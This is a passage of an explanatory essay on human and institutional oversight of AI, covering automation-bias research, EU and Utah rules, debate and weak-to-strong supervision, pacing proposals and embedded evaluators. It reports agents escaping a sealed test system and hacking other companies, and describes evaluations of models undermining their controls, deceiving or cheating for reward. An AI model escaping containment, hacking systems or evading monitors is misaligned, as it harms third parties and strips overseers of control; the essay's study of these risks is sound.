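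Denning argues that machines can never acquire tacit knowledge. According to his publisher's summary, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he warns that it may be impossible to align them reliably with human intentions because they can't read the context that people leave unstated. He also expects networks of AI agents to develop an intelligence of their own that stays below the human level but can still cause severe problems. He considers this a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines.

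That comparison is hard to judge, partly because Denning doubts that human-level AI will ever arrive, so he would rank almost any real danger above superintelligence. But he is right that a system can do damage without being superintelligent. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had broken out of a sealed test system, got onto the internet and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

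Networks can also spread a small misunderstanding. Suppose one agent takes a delivery date from an outdated calendar, a second books a van for that date, and a third sends the invoice. Each did its job correctly given what it received, and someone who checks only the invoice will find nothing wrong. If each of ten agents in a chain has a 2% chance of introducing such a mistake, and none corrects the others, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

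If machines miss context, someone who has the context must supply it before the system acts and review the decision afterwards. When Maria's client moved the meeting by telephone, only Maria knew. Her firm would gain nothing by having a colleague in another city check the assistant's emails, because the colleague would see a date that matched the calendar and approve it.

The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research also wants to keep people closely involved. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk in which he said that digital systems become dangerous when they are separated from people, because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable. One of his examples was Kaizen, a method Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, and the workers found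 ways to improve their own part of it. Weyl said nobody could teach every worker everything about making a car, so managers had to bet on what was most relevant. Whoever designs a reviewer's screen has to make a similar bet, because a reviewer will skim 40 pages about each order but can't spot a wrong delivery date from the total alone.

If Denning is also right that neural networks develop tacit knowledge people can't read, a reviewer can judge what a system does but not why. Limits on what the system is allowed to do then matter more than its explanations. For example, a firm might cap an agent's daily spending and delay any payment the bank couldn't reverse.

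### How well people review machines

People are often poor at this kind of review. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily "automation bias". *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) combined studies of software that advises clinicians. When the advice was wrong, users were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people who had no advice.

Experience helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but not enough to make their checks reliable. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the most experienced were correct about 45% of the time and the least experienced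 about 20%. The experiment took place outside normal clinical work, where a radiologist would have had the patient's history and more at stake.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments to compare people and AI working together with each working alone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A reviewer who knows less than the system may overrule it when it is right and trust it when it is wrong.

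These results are a problem for anyone who hopes to keep a very capable system safe by putting a person in charge of it. But most of the experiments measured average accuracy, and improving that isn't the only reason to have a reviewer. Someone who wrongly overrules a few harmless orders each month may still be worth employing if they also stop an order that would have bankrupted the firm.

The legal scholar Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found that people generally cannot do the oversight such policies require. He also argues that requiring oversight can do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the official who signs off on its decisions. Green proposes that agencies show in advance that a system is suitable and that people can oversee it.

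An organisation can measure m by planting mistakes. Airport X-ray machines test screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of weapons into images of real luggage. If the wholesaler slipped 50 wrong orders into the queue and the employee approved 20, m would be about 0.4. The planted orders would also keep the employee alert. But the wholesaler can plant only mistakes that somebody has thought of, so the true value of m could be higher.

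### Rules for review in Europe and Utah

European law already recognises automation bias. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. When police use AI to recognise someone's face at a distance, at least two people generally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

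These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. Under that deal, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. Nobody therefore knows yet how courts will read the word "effectively". Most firms could comply easily if it means that a reviewer must have the power to stop the system. But courts might decide that reviewers must catch most of the mistakes, and the mammography results suggest that many reviewers won't.

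Utah has tried to match the amount of review to the evidence. In October 2026, a state-approved pilot began in which Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

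The number of patients at each stage limits what a clean record could show. If the AI made a serious mistake with 3% of patients, the chance of seeing none among the first 100 would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. A clean record at that point would therefore be good evidence that the rate is below 3%, but not that it is below 1%. A clean record with 500 patients would be good evidence that the rate is below about 0.6%. Both figures assume the physician notices every mistake. That is doubtful because of automation bias, and because a physician who reads only what the patient told the AI can't supply context the patient left out.

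After the 500th patient, the checks can show whether the system is getting worse, but they no longer protect most individuals. If the physician reviews one prescription in ten, nine in ten bad ones will be missed. The short list of treatments then provides much of the protection, since a mistake with a skin cream is usually less serious than one with a heart drug. Utah has in effect limited L before letting m rise, which the wholesaler failed to do. The same schedule would be reckless for a system whose first serious mistake could kill someone.

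### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor would approve of much in a local trial with ordinary rules. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that this doesn't require drastic policies. In May 2026, they defended that view in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* against the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees that AI will change employment slowly but thinks its dangers may justify stopping companies from releasing some models.

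Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their argument about jobs doesn't settle the matter. A criminal can misuse a new tool without the years of reorganisation a hospital needs to adopt it. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can cope with attacks.

They consider a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it has these features:

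- It restricts people because of harm that someone expects, before any harm has occurred.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency order.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the case for it needs to be. An emergency ban on a model that nobody has yet misused would have all of them, while a law requiring companies to publish their safety tests, passed after debate in Congress, would have few.

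Narayanan and Kapoor object to bans mainly because they think bans wouldn't work for long. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons with enormous effort, and could do so only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. The basic techniques are public, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that models anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep a dangerous ability from spreading, a government would have to restrict those models too, then perhaps research papers and the movement of researchers. They point out that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

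Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms began to spread across the internet, nobody restricted access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws and got better at fixing them. Programs that search for flaws automatically have far outperformed unaided experts for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained the most, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids use AI in the same way.

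For biological weapons, they propose checks on the steps an attacker must take after reading the instructions, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. They point out that an attacker also needs equipment and tacit know-how. People are protected because these skills are hard to put into words, but this protection will weaken if AI gets better at teaching laboratory skills or controlling laboratory robots.

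On this view, many institutions share the oversight. A medical regulator checks the AI that doctors use, a bank's security staff check the bank's systems, and courts deal with those who cause harm. No one has to judge whether a model is safe for every purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this approach depends on many institutions doing their part, and that the US government is bad at getting them to do it. When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that nearly everyone supports, such as independent audits.

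The escape of OpenAI's agents two months later is also hard to fit into their essay, which is about people who misuse AI. Better security at the companies the agents hacked might have stopped them, which is an argument for resilience. But the trouble started inside OpenAI, where a regulator of hospitals or banks has no reason to look.

### When the machine knows more than its overseer

If machines can outthink the people in charge of them, human review will fail even when the reviewer is alert. Nobody could read everything that OpenAI's agents wrote while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. Lean could check the resulting proof, but no program can check a merger plan in the same way. Because great intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, a reviewer can't assume that a plan too clever to understand is harmless.

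In November 2026 OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned that an AI vastly beyond people's understanding may also be beyond their control, even if it is perfectly aligned. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold.

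Researchers have looked for ways to let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed one in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person decides which one won. The person only has to recognise a mistake once the opposing system points it out, not find it unaided.

Suppose the first system offers an argument with 1,024 steps, which is too long for the judge to read. It states what it has established by step 512. If the second system accepts this, the mistake must come later, and if not, it must come earlier. The two then divide the disputed half in the same way. The number of divisions needed is

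log₂(number of steps)

which is 10 for 1,024 steps and only 20 for about a million. At the end there is one disputed step, and the judge checks that.

This works only if the honest side can tell which half contains the mistake. A dishonest debater may be able to build an argument so tangled that its opponent can't locate the error, even knowing the conclusion is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes having the second system estimate how likely each claim is to be true instead of picking one to attack. The paper proves that this can defeat such arguments under certain assumptions, but a proof about ideal debaters doesn't guarantee that trained models will behave that way.

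Experiments give some support to debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models argue about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they heard no arguments. Weaker models acting as judges scored 76% and 48%. But the debaters could quote from the story, so the judges had some reliable evidence. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. The results were mixed when the judge had the same information but was less capable, which is closer to the situation people would be in with a superintelligence.

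The outcome also depends on how large the gap in ability is. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures it with Elo ratings, which come from chess. With a gap of D points, the weaker side's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

so a player 400 points behind can expect about 9%. The researchers had models play four games in which one side oversees the other. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the overseer succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, but only 10.0% of the time when it had to detect a secret weakness planted in computer code. A company could not safely rely on either figure alone.

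Another approach trains a strong model on a weaker one's judgements. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI had a small model label examples, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on the labels. They measured success by

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered two thirds of the gap. This can work because the strong model may already know how to do the task and need only a rough indication of what people want. With the best method, a model at the level of GPT-4 that learned from one at the level of GPT-2 did nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

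Anthropic's automated researchers later recovered nearly all of the gap on the task they worked on, but their methods worked much less well on programming. Researchers can measure the gap only because they have the correct labels. Nobody would have those labels for a superhuman system, so we couldn't tell whether the student had learned what its supervisor meant or learned to repeat its supervisor's mistakes.

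If these methods work, machines will do most of the checking, and people will have to test those machines. They can do this with problems whose answers they know, much as a firm can plant wrong orders. They would then have to trust that the results also hold for problems they can't solve. The judge also has to choose true arguments over persuasive ones, and o3 persuaded people while mostly ignoring what they knew.

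### Slowing down until oversight catches up

Many people who build AI doubt that such methods will be ready in time. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Senior executives were among the signatories, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). By early August, Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324.

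The letter was easier to sign because it asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI supported it as a company, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and said that AI might one day speed up AI development so much that the world would need to control the pace.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. In November he set out principles for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still opposes stopping development, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely.

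His proposed law would require companies to assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model (one of the most capable) or start using one internally. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists the other main elements. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models, and the government could block their release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company. A speed limit would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, and further rules would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

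The speed limit could require a company to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Research would be delayed by less than that, because work would continue with the old model. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company would do in 90 days what it could have done in 45, and so lose 45 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which on the same assumption would delay its research by a week. It has also put off training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Ninety days may be enough to run existing safety tests, but probably not to invent a way for people to supervise a model smarter than they are.

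David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This is a serious objection to a broad law, because a $5 million audit would hardly matter to a company with billions in revenue but would bankrupt a start-up with ten employees. However, Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, and a law could exempt the rest. It would be difficult to decide which models count as frontier models, since a small company might need expensive tests to show that its model falls below the threshold. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and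 strip of their safeguards.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious for another reason. He agrees that an unregulated race is likely to turn out badly, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing it. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Amodei partly answers him in his November essay, writing that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because a single company that doesn't comply could put the public at risk.

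No new laws had passed by early December. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and their leaders have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that he expected the administration to veto anything they pass.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

One of Amodei's proposals is already in use. Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, and that such tests could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring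 covers every copy of the model, which testing the model alone can't reveal. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company and examine how it trains, tests and monitors its models. Their checks are useful even when they can't follow a model's reasoning. An evaluator who could never judge a superhuman system's plan can still find out whether anyone was monitoring the system, or whether managers ignored a warning.

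In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. They work in its offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to see that material on the public's behalf, so they should not own shares in the company. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

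A few weeks later, the heavy redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research showed how much that exception can cover. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it in a model's reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes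 a narrower task, a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward.

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but says the agreements don't meet that promise. Apollo insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work in public, and has used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's account that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect it if they did.

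All these arrangements are voluntary, so a company could end them if a report embarrassed it. A law could prevent that. It could also settle who pays the evaluators, since an organisation that depends on one company for access or income has a reason to be lenient towards it.

### When a safeguard against one risk worsens another

A safeguard that lowers one term in the expected-loss formula can raise another. Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection to restrictions on AI models. If a country relies on keeping dangerous models out of circulation, it has less reason to secure its hospitals' computers. If someone then finds a cheaper way to train such a model, the attacks arrive all at once. Suppose a restriction halves the number of attacks, but neglected defences triple the damage from each one. The expected loss then rises by 50% (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

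Slowing down has a similar problem. If American companies wait and Chinese companies don't, the most capable systems may end up with developers who take fewer precautions. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with strict controls on chip exports to China, but that makes it harder to win China's cooperation on safety, which he also wants. A slower pace would also delay help for defenders. In November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so cryptographers have time to respond, but they might have had less if an attacker's model had found it first.

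Giving evaluators greater access also gives more people information they could leak, which is one reason companies demand redactions. The redactions then hide evidence the public needs to judge the risk. Even human review can backfire if a manager gives an agent more power because someone is supposedly checking it.

Safeguards may still be useful despite this objection, since doing nothing can also lead to losses. But anyone proposing a safeguard should estimate its effect on the total expected loss, including the effect of what people will stop doing because they feel protected. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that testing models before release could help if it gives defenders more time to prepare. A government that delays a model by three months could use that time to have hospitals and power companies fix the flaws the model has found.
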